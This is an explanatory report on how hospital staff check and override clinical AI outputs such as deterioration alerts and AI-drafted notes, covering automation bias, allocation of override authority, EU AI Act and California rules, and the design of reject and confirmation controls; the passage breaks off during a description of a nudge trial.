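# Overriding clinical AI: staff competency, workplace culture and technical controls

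## What it takes to override a clinical AI system

Clinical AI is software that uses a learned model to predict, classify, recommend, draft or act in the care of patients. Hospitals use it to warn staff when patients are getting worse, to read scans and to write up consultations. Every such system gets some cases wrong. The usual safeguard is for a nurse, doctor or other member of staff to check the output and, if it is wrong, override it by deciding to go against it.

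Human override of a clinical AI system can fail for ordinary reasons. A nurse may have no time to check the output. A doctor may miss the mistake, or notice it and let it pass because a senior colleague trusts the tool. The override button may not work. Some of these failures come from the software, some from gaps in staff knowledge and others from the workplace, and a hospital with one budget has to decide which to fix first. That decision depends on what makes an override possible in practice, and on whether training, professional norms and workplace culture matter as much as the design of the system.

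### What the software puts in front of staff

On a general ward, a clinical AI system's output is often a number or an alarm. The software estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate and alerts a nurse or doctor if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

In radiology, pathology and endoscopy, AI tools analyse an image and mark a suspect region, assign a label or give a probability. These tools make up most of the regulated market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026), using a slightly earlier edition of the same list, counted 1,039 imaging tools among just over 1,300 devices. The tools' quality varies with the task. *Artificial Intelligence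 in Gastroenterology* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in 12 English hospitals of software that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy. The software raised the share of procedures that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, from 48.4% to 56.6%. Identifying the type of polyp proved harder, and in another evaluation the software was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% for experienced endoscopists.

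Language models draft visit notes, summarise records and answer clinicians' requests for advice. Their errors are hard to catch because the prose is fluent, and *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) warns of plausible but made-up clinical information. The Congressional Research Service notes that, as of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device built on generative AI. US law also excludes some administrative and decision-support software from the definition of a device. Much of the checking therefore falls to whoever signs the note.

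Other systems act unless someone stops them. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* discusses a prostate MRI tool that rules out cases by itself and sends uncertain ones to manual review. Staff have to be able to override its decisions and route a scan to a radiologist, for instance when the image quality is poor. Other examples are automated insulin delivery and "agentic" systems, which plan and carry out a series of digital steps.

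These kinds of system differ in what happens when staff do nothing. A nurse who ignores an alert has in effect rejected it. A draft note stays unsigned, though signing it takes only a second. The prostate tool's decision stands unless someone intervenes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the field's usual terms, in which a human "in the loop" approves each decision and one "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong. When the volume is high, people tend to start approving decisions without checking them. Watching depends on vigilance, which also declines, and on some signal that distinguishes a bad action from a merely unusual one.

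### A hospital's deterioration alert

A hypothetical hospital installs an AI alert system on its general wards, similar to products that already exist. The software reads each patient's vital signs, blood results and nursing notes, estimates the risk that the patient will deteriorate over the next few hours, and alerts the ward nurse when the risk passes a threshold. The nurse can dismiss the alert or call the rapid response team, a group of clinicians who come to the bedside quickly.

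Researchers have been working on such systems for years. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, a 2021 trial protocol, describes one that detects patterns in nurses' documentation, on the theory that worried nurses watch and chart more. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out a trial of a cardiac arrest alert across several hospitals.

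The hospital's alert can fail to go off when it should, or it can go off for a patient who is fine. The second error will be common. An older review by Linnen and colleagues, which *MultiCardioNet* cites, found that statistical and machine-learning models produced 4.9 alerts for each true case, compared with 7.1 for simpler points-based scores. Even at the lower figure, about four in five alerts are false, so a nurse who dismisses most of them is usually right, which is poor preparation for responding to a true alert.

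A clinical AI system can also fail to flag a patient who is getting worse. Commonly used early warning scores often detect fewer than 25% of events, according to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, though performance varies widely between institutions, and clinicians often notice subtle signs first. A low score is also an output that staff can override, but doing so means calling the team without an alert to point to, and nothing on the screen prompts them to consider it.

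### Rejecting one output and pausing the whole system

An override concerns one patient and one output, whereas a pause takes the system out of use for a ward, a site or the whole organisation, temporarily or permanently. They require different evidence and usually different people.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, gives an example from radiology. A radiologist sees that the tool has got a scan wrong and changes that patient's report. A clinical safety officer reviews patterns across many patients, and the clinical lead may suspend the tool for the affected conditions, inform the digital team and report to the vendor. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also separates overriding an output from stopping the system. One point covers the ability to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and the next covers the ability to interrupt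 the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

People can override an AI system's wrong outputs without suspecting that the system itself is failing. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI aid that grew steadily worse until all its outputs were wrong. In that final stage, every right answer required overriding the AI, and participants answered correctly 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Afterwards, only 12.5% reported, unprompted, that the system had become less reliable.

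### Missed errors, unneeded overrides and automation bias

Staff can accept a wrong output, which is a missed error, or reject a correct one, which is an unneeded override. A nurse who trusts a low risk score while the patient develops sepsis has missed an error, and one who dismisses a correct alert has made an unneeded override. The harm to the patient may be the same. Any measure that makes staff more suspicious of all the software's outputs will probably prevent some missed errors but cause some unneeded overrides.

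Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, or to miss what the system failed to flag. It is only one cause of missed errors. A nurse who checks carefully but doesn't know the relevant physiology will miss errors too. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) argues that the bias is most dangerous when the operator is short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative, and finds all three conditions in the laboratories where pathologists read bone marrow samples.

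Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that when a system is reliable, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other work. It would therefore be unfair to call their inattention plain laziness. A long run without bad consequences then makes them careless. Nurses also get less practice at spotting a hospital alert's mistakes as the alert improves.

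### Four steps to a successful override

An override protects the patient only if staff have the chance to check the output, recognise that it is wrong and decide to act, and if their action then takes effect. The table shows these steps for a nurse who has just received a false alert.

| Step | On the ward | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Chance to check | The nurse has a few minutes and can see the readings behind the score | Organisational conditions (time, staffing), with technical controls supplying the information |
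| Recognition | The nurse realises that a loose oxygen probe produced the low reading | Professional competency, with help from the display |
| Decision to act | The nurse dismisses the alert and gives the reason, though the protocol says to call | Organisational conditions (authority, protection from blame), and confidence in one's own judgement |
| Effect | The dismissal registers and the system stops escalating | Technical controls |

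"Technical controls" here means features that let or help staff check, reject, reverse or stop the system. "Professional competency" covers clinical knowledge, knowledge of the tool, and the judgement to tell wrong outputs from right ones and act accordingly. "Organisational conditions" means the authority, time and protection from reprisal that staff have when they decide, along with staffing levels and incentives.

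The right-hand column is a simplification, but it fits the research on oversight fairly well. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer needs four things to be effective: causal power (the ability to change what happens), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). They also mark which practical factors help or hinder each condition. All five technical features on their list, such as intervention options and understandable outputs, affect causal power or epistemic access, and none affects self-control or intentions. Training is the only factor they mark as helping with all four. These marks reflect the researchers' considered judgement, not measurements.

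Gaube and colleagues divide the work into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. For monitoring, the information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. For intervening, the overseer must be able to act, which includes having permission, skill and willingness, and the action must be feasible, which includes the effort and cost of taking it. People writing a specification can easily overlook permission and willingness, because a reject button can work properly even if nobody on the ward feels entitled to press it.

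Clinicians want the authority to override AI systems, but they may not have time to use it. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study in acute care, participants repeatedly raised override authority, and only 47% of survey respondents agreed that AI systems give reliable and accurate insights. Radiologists in *From resistance to reliance* also regarded human oversight as fundamental, but heavy workloads, which are much of the reason for buying the software, could make their review of its outputs superficial.

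### Two starting positions

One of two common views treats oversight as a property of the system. The European Commission's text for Article 14 of the AI Act opens by requiring providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while in use. There is a reasonable argument for this view. A hospital can inspect a technical control before buying it, and unlike staffing, the control is the same on a Sunday night as on a Tuesday morning. Good workplace culture also can't give a nurse a way to see the inputs or reject the output if the product doesn't provide one.

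The other view treats oversight as a property of the workplace. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states, "Oversight is an organisational design problem before it is an interface one." Tambone and colleagues similarly argue that a duty to supervise or override means nothing if the professional lacks the time, information, training, authority or support to carry it out. They add that clinicians must be competent to judge the output independently, against the evidence and the patient, or they merely confirm what the machine has produced.

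The AI Act covers both. Alongside the design duty, the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital can comply with both duties and still not know how to prioritise its spending.

### The steps as a chain of probabilities

Some arithmetic helps here. Take only the cases in which the AI output is wrong. The probability that an override succeeds is then a product:

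P(success) = P(check) × P(recognise, given a check) × P(act, given recognition) × P(effect, given action)

Suppose, using invented figures, that staff on the hospital's wards have the chance to check 90% of the AI's wrong outputs, notice the error in 60% of those, and act on 70% of the errors they notice, and that the override control works 95% of the time. Staff then successfully override about 36 of every 100 wrong outputs (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 0.36). Of the other 64, nobody had the chance to check 10, staff checked 36 without noticing the error, they noticed the error in 16 but followed the output anyway, and they tried to override 2 but the control failed.

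The total is poor for the ward, even though no single step looks terrible. The comparisons below change one thing at a time. In them, "stop function" means the control the nurse uses to reject an output or halt an action.

| Change (invented figures) | Share of wrong outputs overridden |
|---|---|
| None | 0.36 |
| Stop function works every time (0.95 to 1) | 0.38 |
| Staff more willing to act (0.7 to 0.9) | 0.46 |
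| Staff better at recognition (0.6 to 0.8) | 0.48 |
| Better recognition and more willingness together | 0.62 |
| No stop function at all | 0 |

The table partly favours the workplace over technical controls. Perfecting a control that already works 95% of the time adds almost nothing to the total, while better recognition or more willingness to act adds a lot, and improving both adds more than the sum of their separate gains. But this result depends on the starting figures. If the stop function worked only half the time, the total would drop to 0.19, and repairing it to 0.95 would bring the total back to 0.36, a bigger gain than the table shows for either change in staff alone. The zero in the last row shows that even very well-trained staff achieve nothing without a stop function, and the total would also be zero if the function were perfect but nobody dared use it. The model therefore gives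 no general answer to which matters more. The weakest step has the most room for improvement, and hospitals will differ in which step that is.

The model's biggest omission is that the factors influence one another. The formula is sound, since each probability is conditional on the steps before it, but it is a mistake to assume that one probability can be changed without affecting the others. If a hospital requires nurses to type a reason before dismissing an alert, that is a technical control, yet its largest effect may be on the decision to act. Sterz and colleagues note that accountability can make overseers more attentive, but also that people who must file a report after each override may hold back when they can't easily explain themselves. The requirement could therefore make nurses more likely to recognize a wrong alert but less willing to dismiss it.

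Confidence also links the steps, because people can become less ready to insist on a judgement even when it is right. In the heart-sound experiment, Schlicker and colleagues found that among participants who first judged each recording unaided, confidence in those judgements fell as the AI got worse, although accuracy did not.

Weaknesses in other links of the chain take months to show. Gitau worries that pathologists who leave routine cell reading to software will lose the skill they need to catch its errors. Losing a clinical skill by relying on a system that performs it is called deskilling. If it happened here, pathologists would recognise fewer of the software's errors each year, even though the software had not changed. An alert built on nurses' charting, like CONCERN, might weaken if nurses came to rely on it and charted less, because the model would lose part of the signal it uses.

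Finally, the chain covers only wrong outputs, so it leaves out unnecessary overrides of correct ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. Staff who override 36% of the wrong outputs make 18 warranted overrides. If they also override 2% of the 950 correct outputs, they make 19 unnecessary ones.

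## Deciding who may override what

When a nurse dismisses an alert, she uses authority that the hospital either gave her or left her to assume. If nobody has written down which, she has to work it out at the bedside. The hospital therefore has to decide who may override what before anyone designs controls or schedules training.

In practice, the hospital lists every point where an AI output affects care. For each one, it records who sees the output, who may reject it, how quickly, whom they call if they disagree, and what happens if nobody acts. Some of these points are easy to miss. A deterioration alert is obvious, but the risk score behind it may also set the order in which a doctor sees patients on the evening round, and a low score affects care by leaving a patient on routine observations.

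### A map for the deterioration alert

In the hypothetical hospital, a nurse, a junior doctor and a consultant (the senior doctor responsible for the patient) share the work. Their map might look like this, though the time limits are invented.

| Where the output affects care | Who sees it | Who may reject it | Time limit | Whom to call in a disagreement | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
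| Alert on the ward | Nurse caring for the patient | Nurse, after seeing the patient | 10 minutes | Junior doctor, then consultant | The alert passes to the junior doctor |
| Alert passed on | Junior doctor | Junior doctor, after examining the patient | 20 minutes | Consultant | The system pages the rapid response team |
| Low score, no alert | Anyone who opens the chart | Anyone, by calling the junior doctor or the team | None | Consultant | The patient stays on routine observations |
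| Order of patients on the evening round | Junior doctor | Junior doctor, or a nurse who asks to move a patient up | Before the round | Consultant | Patients with the lowest scores wait longest |
| Repeated alerts for a patient whose care plan rules out intensive care | Nurse and junior doctor | Consultant, who can mute alerts for that patient | Same day | A second consultant | The alerts continue |

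Suppose the system sends an alert at 2 a.m. for a man who had bowel surgery two days ago. The nurse finds him breathing slightly fast and thinks the alert is right. The junior doctor, on the phone from another ward, thinks pain explains the readings and wants to dismiss it. A map of who may override what allows the nurse to ring the consultant without the junior doctor's permission. Without it, the doctor's view would probably prevail. The hospital can add a rule that the more cautious option stands until the consultant answers, so either the junior doctor has to come and examine the patient or the nurse calls the rapid response team.

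That rule deliberately treats the two possible mistakes differently. An unneeded visit takes a doctor 15 minutes, while a missed deterioration can be fatal, so it makes sense to let almost anyone escalate and to be stricter about who may dismiss. But a hospital can restrict dismissal too much. Suppose only doctors could dismiss alerts, each ward produced five a night, and one junior doctor covered six wards. Thirty alerts at 15 minutes each would fill seven and a half hours of a twelve-hour shift. At 4.9 alerts per true case, the rate given earlier for statistical models, only about six would be real. The doctor would soon be dismissing alerts by phone. It is probably safer to let the nurse dismiss them, provided she has seen the patient.

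The last column of the table needs the most thought. An ignored alert shouldn't lapse, so it passes to the next person. But a busy nurse may learn to let alerts time out and leave the problem to the doctor, so somebody has to count how many get passed on that way.

### Separate powers over one output and over the system

None of the three clinicians in the table can change the threshold for the alert or switch the alert off for the ward, so someone else needs those powers. The framework by Gaube and colleagues, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar, helps in deciding who should have them. It divides oversight into layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight reviews many cases over days or weeks and can lead to changes in the AI system, staff training or the workflow. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts.

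In the paper's radiology example, the tool reads CT scans of the head, flags possible bleeding and moves urgent scans up the worklist. The radiologist reporting the scan may correct an output, stop displaying it, and alert the stroke team or neurosurgeons immediately. Senior radiologists, the leads for each type of imaging, and the safety and quality teams may narrow the tool's use, suspend it or demand an update. They watch for changes in alert rates, clusters of overrides and unusual processing times, which a radiologist working through individual scans can't see. They review these weekly or monthly, and after an incident or software update. A governance committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients.

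This separation makes sense because the person correcting an output is often badly placed to judge the system. In the heart-sound experiment, for example, most participants failed to report that their AI aid had become unreliable. But the separation also means that a radiologist who sees the tool fail on three scans in a row can correct all three and still have no power to stop it misleading a colleague.

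Gaube and colleagues' other examples divide the powers differently. Air traffic controllers and their supervisors may disable a malfunctioning system immediately, and people who use automated insulin delivery can turn the automation off. The framework gives no general rule for choosing between these arrangements. One reasonable approach is to let front-line staff stop a system when harm comes quickly and they have a fallback ready to use in place of the AI. A deterioration alert is a harder case, because a nurse who switched it off for the ward would also remove it from patients she isn't looking after. She should be able to reject any alert and to reach someone with wider powers at any hour.

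That person might be a named clinical lead, with a deputy for nights and weekends. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, describe such a role in a hypothetical cancer centre that uses AI to suggest treatments. The centre's "AI Clinical Lead" can disable the recommendations at once and leave the system showing only the patient's data. The deterioration alert could have the same option, since staff might still want to see the vital signs when they no longer trust the score. A senior physician at the centre also logs the problems that staff report, and a committee reviews the log every month. The alert would need something similar, because a clinical lead can't act on failures that nurses correct but don't report.

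Each power should belong to one role at a time. Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave oversight to the other. This evidence is useful but limited, because they completed the templates themselves and finding a gap on paper does not show that patients do better.

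### Decisions that nobody can review in time

For some outputs, no honest answer exists to the question of who may reject them. The hospital can find these with two simple comparisons.

One test is whether a person has time to intervene. The hospital compares the time between an output and its effect with the time a person needs to notice the output, check it and act. An insulin pump that adjusts a dose while its user is asleep fails this test. The user can change the settings beforehand or review the night's doses in the morning, but nobody approves each dose.

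The other test concerns volume. The hospital multiplies the number of outputs per hour by the minutes a proper check takes, and compares the result with the minutes staff have available. Suppose the deterioration system recalculates a score every 15 minutes for each of 30 patients. Checking all 120 scores an hour at one minute each would take two hours of staff time for every hour of the shift. Checking the alerts is manageable, since five a night at ten minutes each take 50 minutes. The system therefore passes the test for its alerts but fails it for its low scores. This is a problem because a falsely low score is the error that leaves a sick patient unnoticed.

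Approval in batches is another sign that notes aren't being checked properly. A doctor who signs 40 AI-drafted notes in 20 minutes has spent an average of 30 seconds on each. If a proper check takes three minutes, checking all 40 would have taken two hours, so the signatures are little evidence that the doctor checked the notes.

Hospitals will have to time their own staff to get these figures. *Guiding AI in radiology* (Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025), a statement from the European Society of Radiology, called for research on mental load in healthcare as a basis for sensible thresholds for human oversight. These thresholds would have to vary with the task, because a nurse can check a loose probe in seconds but a radiologist may need several minutes to assess a faint shadow on a scan.

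When individual review isn't feasible, the hospital has to replace it with other safeguards and put a named person in charge of them. It can set limits beforehand, such as a maximum dose or a rule that uncertain cases go to a person. It can also review samples and overall patterns afterwards, provided the reviewer has the power to restrict the system. For low scores, the best safeguard is probably one that doesn't depend on the score. Nurses keep taking observations on a fixed schedule, and they may call the team if they are worried, whatever the score. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which several AI components interact, and that these systems may need guardrails before deployment.

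If no replacement is good enough, the system shouldn't act without a person's approval, and the hospital has to accept a slower process. Just writing "nurse" in the box would be worse. Gaube and colleagues warn that nominal oversight can create an illusion of control and lead an organisation to blame the overseer for failures she couldn't prevent.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act splits the work between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which on the ward means the hospital.

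Article 14 concerns the provider's design of high-risk systems. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article refers to overseers in the plural, so a hospital seems free to let nurses dismiss alerts while a clinical lead holds the power to suspend the system. The provider can build some oversight measures into the product and specify others for the hospital to carry out, so the article also affects staffing to some extent.

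Article 26 makes the hospital responsible for staffing oversight and for giving its overseers real authority. Dennstädt and colleagues read the two articles together as meaning that overseers need both permission and the technical means to adapt or deactivate the system. Beyond that, the Act leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources, and it sets no staffing ratio or minimum time per output. Dennstädt and colleagues recommend a governance committee, but as good practice rather than a legal requirement.

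Neither article applies to medical devices yet. In June 2026, Dennstädt and colleagues wrote that the high-risk duties would become enforceable that August, and cited an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready. A month later, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under the laws listed in Annex I. Those laws include the Medical Device Regulation, so the August 2028 date covers AI medical devices that need assessment by an outside body, probably including the deterioration alert.

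It may be unclear whether some tools fall under Annex III, which includes systems for triaging patients in emergency care. Kotter and colleagues asked in 2025 whether software that reorders a radiologist's worklist is comparable. The answer could now also affect which of the two dates applies, and they are eight months apart.

Under the Omnibus, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a particular type and model before the cut-off date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hospital could therefore install an alert in 2029 that did not have to meet Article 14. The hospital should ask the vendor when the model first went on sale and ask for the contract to include the override and stop functions.

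The other provision requires the European Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit certain AI Act requirements because laws such as the Medical Device Regulation already give equal or better protection. The Commission can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the design duties in Article 14 but not the hospital's staffing duty in Article 26. The recitals, which explain the amendments, mention no change to the wording of either article, but the Commission could still narrow the design duties for medical devices while the staffing duty stays the same.

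Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies, and the Omnibus weakened it from 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures to "support the development" of it, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the law requires no standard course or certificate. The regulator still recommends keeping records, and warns that a lack of literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed.

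The change is smaller for nurses on the map than it first appears. A hospital might satisfy Article 4 with a sensible course that some staff barely understand. Once Article 26 applies, though, the people the hospital assigns to oversee a high-risk system must have the necessary competence, and attending the course won't prove that they do.

### California's "reasonable steps"

California took a different approach in Assembly Bill 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Sheppard's summary, *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices must take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed professional's ability to exercise independent judgement when an AI system informs care. The law covers AI systems that produce predictions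 or recommendations to aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, a description that fits deterioration alerts well.

In *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), another law firm, Holland & Knight, reads the duty more strongly, as requiring reasonable steps to ensure that the professional actually exercises independent judgement. A doctor who batch-approves 40 AI treatment suggestions with one click could, at least on paper, have judged each one, but almost certainly didn't. Under Sheppard's wording, the hospital might argue that it had preserved the doctor's judgement, but it would have a much harder time defending itself under Holland & Knight's.

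Neither firm reports a definition of "reasonable steps" or a rule on approving outputs in batches. Enforcement may eventually settle both points. Until then, a hospital's best evidence is probably a map of who could reject each output, with figures showing that they had time to do so. Even under the weaker wording, a doctor with 30 seconds per case seems unlikely to have kept much ability to judge.

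The law is clearer about what AI may not do. Health facilities can't let it independently perform clinical functions that require a professional licence, or use it to instruct unlicensed staff to perform them. This affects the first and last columns of the map. A hospital would have a legal problem if it used an alert to instruct a healthcare assistant to change a drug dose, or if its system prescribed treatment by itself when a doctor didn't respond. Paging the rapid response team is probably allowed, since it brings licensed people to the patient. The law also exempts automated documentation that involves no professional judgement. This exemption may cover a tool that files letters, but it less obviously covers one that drafts a note and suggests a diagnosis.

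A separate law, SB 503, requires those who deploy clinical AI to monitor its effects and deal with risks of biased care. This gives California hospitals another reason to appoint someone to look for patterns across cases. Governor Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected staff from retaliation for declining to follow an AI system.

### Professional regulators

The nurse and the two doctors on the map also answer to professional regulators, which in the UK are the Nursing and Midwifery Council for nurses and the General Medical Council for doctors. Their codes have long required professionals to work within the limits of their competence and to act when a patient is at risk. Those duties apply wherever advice comes from, so a nurse who follows a wrong alert is still accountable for her decision.

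In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, Smith and Ives (2025) reported that the codes of both councils, and of the regulator for allied professions such as physiotherapy, did not mention AI. The professional body for radiographers had written its own guidance on AI. Smith and Ives wanted common guidance for all the professions, because separate rules could lead people on the same team to work in conflicting ways. This could happen when an alert passes from a nurse to a doctor. Regulators may have added to their guidance since then, so a hospital should check the current version for each profession before it finalizes its map.

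Smith and Ives also ran a pilot survey in mid-2024, with 42 respondents who were mostly patients and health professionals. Respondents felt strongly that professionals should be accountable for their use of AI. One respondent added the condition that professionals must be free to choose whether to use it. A ward nurse usually lacks that choice, because the hospital bought the alert and it goes off whether she wants it or not. Some respondents also felt that being able to ignore an AI system currently protects professional autonomy, and that this freedom might shrink. The sample was small, and the researchers did not claim that the findings applied more widely. Still, the point about choice is a fair objection to any rule that holds the nurse responsible but places no duty on her employer.

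In California, the Medical Board or the Osteopathic Medical Board has jurisdiction over a physician who violates AB 1979, and Holland & Knight describes a violation as unprofessional conduct.

### Oversight as design and as staffing

These rules place the burden on different people, and only some of them specify what a system or a workplace must provide.

| Text | Who has the duty | Design of the system | Staffing and training |
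|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Detailed list of abilities, including override and stop | Only through measures the provider leaves to the hospital |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Hospital | None of its own | Competence, training, authority and support |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Provider and hospital | None | Support for AI literacy, with no required level |
| California AB 1979 | Health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices | Left open | Left open, though the result must protect professional judgement |
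| UK professional codes | The individual professional | None | Personal competence and conduct |

The AI Act is the most even-handed, but its two halves are not equally precise. An inspector would struggle to test whether a nurse had enough "support" on a night when two colleagues were off sick. California's approach avoids a list of features that might soon go out of date, but leaves hospitals to guess what will count as reasonable. The professional codes apply on every shift, yet they bind the person with the least control over staffing levels or the choice of software.

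None of these texts limits how many alerts one nurse may handle or sets a minimum time for each. A hospital can put such limits in its own map. In the EU, staff may also be able to bargain for them, because the AI Act allows national laws and collective agreements that give workers better protection when employers use AI (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

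## Designing the technical controls

Under the hospital's map, a nurse may dismiss an alert once she has seen the patient. To do that well, she needs information on the screen that helps her judge whether the alert is right, and a working button to dismiss it. Technical controls can carry out a decision, as the button does, or try to improve it, as the on-screen information does. The evidence on controls that try to improve decisions is mixed.

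### Rejecting, editing, confirming and undoing

A reject function handles the last step of an override, putting the decision into effect, and it can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a loose probe gives an oxygen reading of 82% and the nurse dismisses the resulting alert. If this removes the message but not the bad reading, the software will calculate the same high score 15 minutes later and alert her again. Meanwhile, the score may still move the patient up the list for the doctor's evening round.

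An edit function would let a clinician mark a reading as faulty so that the software recalculates the score without it. In a draft note, it would let a doctor delete an invented symptom and keep the rest of the summary. However, an error can survive in documents already drafted from the note. If a doctor corrects a dose in the note, a discharge letter that the software drafted from the earlier version may still have the old dose.

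Requiring confirmation gives staff a chance to check an action before the system takes it, for instance before an agentic tool orders a test. But after dozens of identical dialog boxes, most people will click without reading. A box that names the action and the patient ("Stop insulin for bed 12?") at least gives them something to notice, unlike a generic "Are you sure?"

Undo also helps with the last step, and it lets staff reverse their own slips, such as dismissing the alert for the wrong patient. It can't reverse a dose that a patient has already received. Designers can make more actions reversible by delaying them, for example by holding a letter for ten minutes before sending it. If a nurse restores an alert 20 minutes after dismissing it, the hospital's ten-minute limit for alerts has already passed, so the alert should go straight to the junior doctor instead of restarting the limit.

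### How much effort a rejection should take

Designers can make dismissing an AI alert quick or slow. One-click dismissal suits busy nurses but lets them dismiss a true alert without thinking. Requiring a reason may make them think, but it may also make them less willing to dismiss a false alert.

*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) reviews earlier work on this kind of friction. Hard stops, which block the user completely, often lead staff to invent unsafe workarounds. Softer prompts that ask for a brief justification have reduced inappropriate prescribing. The researchers then simulated psychologists using an AI diagnosis tool, based on 276 clinical interviews but without any real psychologists taking part. They found that a confirmation step raised acceptance of the AI's output by 23%. The simulation's friction rule turned improbable overrides into acceptances, so its design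 partly determined the direction of the result. The result still illustrates the risk that staff who accept more outputs will also miss more errors.

At the rate used earlier, about 20 of every 100 alerts on the hypothetical ward are true and 80 are false. The nurses' responses below are invented.

| Of 100 alerts | One-click dismissal | Mandatory reason box |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts dismissed | 75 | 60 |
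| False alerts followed (missed errors) | 5 | 20 |
| True alerts dismissed (unneeded overrides) | 6 | 2 |
| Nurses' time spent on dismissals | 7 minutes, at 5 seconds each | 41 minutes, at 40 seconds each |

With the box, nurses dismiss four fewer true alerts, but doctors visit 15 more patients who are fine, which takes three and three-quarter hours at 15 minutes a visit. At five alerts a night, the 100 alerts cover 20 nights, so the typing adds less than two minutes a night. On these figures, the box is probably worth having.

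The choice that does more harm when it is mistaken should take more effort. For the ward alert, that choice is dismissal, but for a tool that suggests stopping a medicine, it is acceptance. If a doctor can accept the tool's suggestion with one click but has to write a sentence to reject it, the design makes the more dangerous choice easier.

One compromise is to let the nurse tap one of a few reasons, such as "faulty reading" or "patient seen, no concern", and add text only if she wants to. That takes a few seconds, but the hospital learns little if most nurses tap the first option. Another is to let her dismiss the alert immediately and explain later in the shift. This removes the pressure at the bedside, but she loses a pause in which she might have changed her mind.

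### Showing confidence and inputs

When there are too many outputs to check properly, staff need to know which ones to focus on. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that used the AI's known strengths and weaknesses, or that concentrated on borderline cases.

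A confidence display is meant to support that kind of selective checking, so it serves recognition. The displayed confidence is well calibrated if about 80 of every 100 outputs marked 80% confident are right. But a model can be well calibrated on average and still give a wrong output with high confidence for the patient with the loose probe, because it calculates its confidence from the same false reading.

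Showing the inputs behind the AI's output helps staff catch a faulty reading. If the screen shows an oxygen reading of 82% at 2.04 a.m., next to 96% half an hour earlier, the nurse has a reason to check the probe, which takes seconds. Showing too many inputs, such as a full list of 60 laboratory values, would hide the one that matters.

### A randomised trial of a nudge

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a confidence display as a behavioural nudge, which changes how a choice appears without removing any options. In their trial, reported in a June 2026 preprint, 72 physicians with AI training each assessed six written cases. They could consult or ignore advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and in three of the cases the advice contained a deliberate, clinically significant error.

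The control group saw the advice alone. The treatment group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, shown to set realistic expectations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations among the possible remedies for automation bias. The second rated each piece of advice with a number and a traffic light, based on the average rating from three language models.

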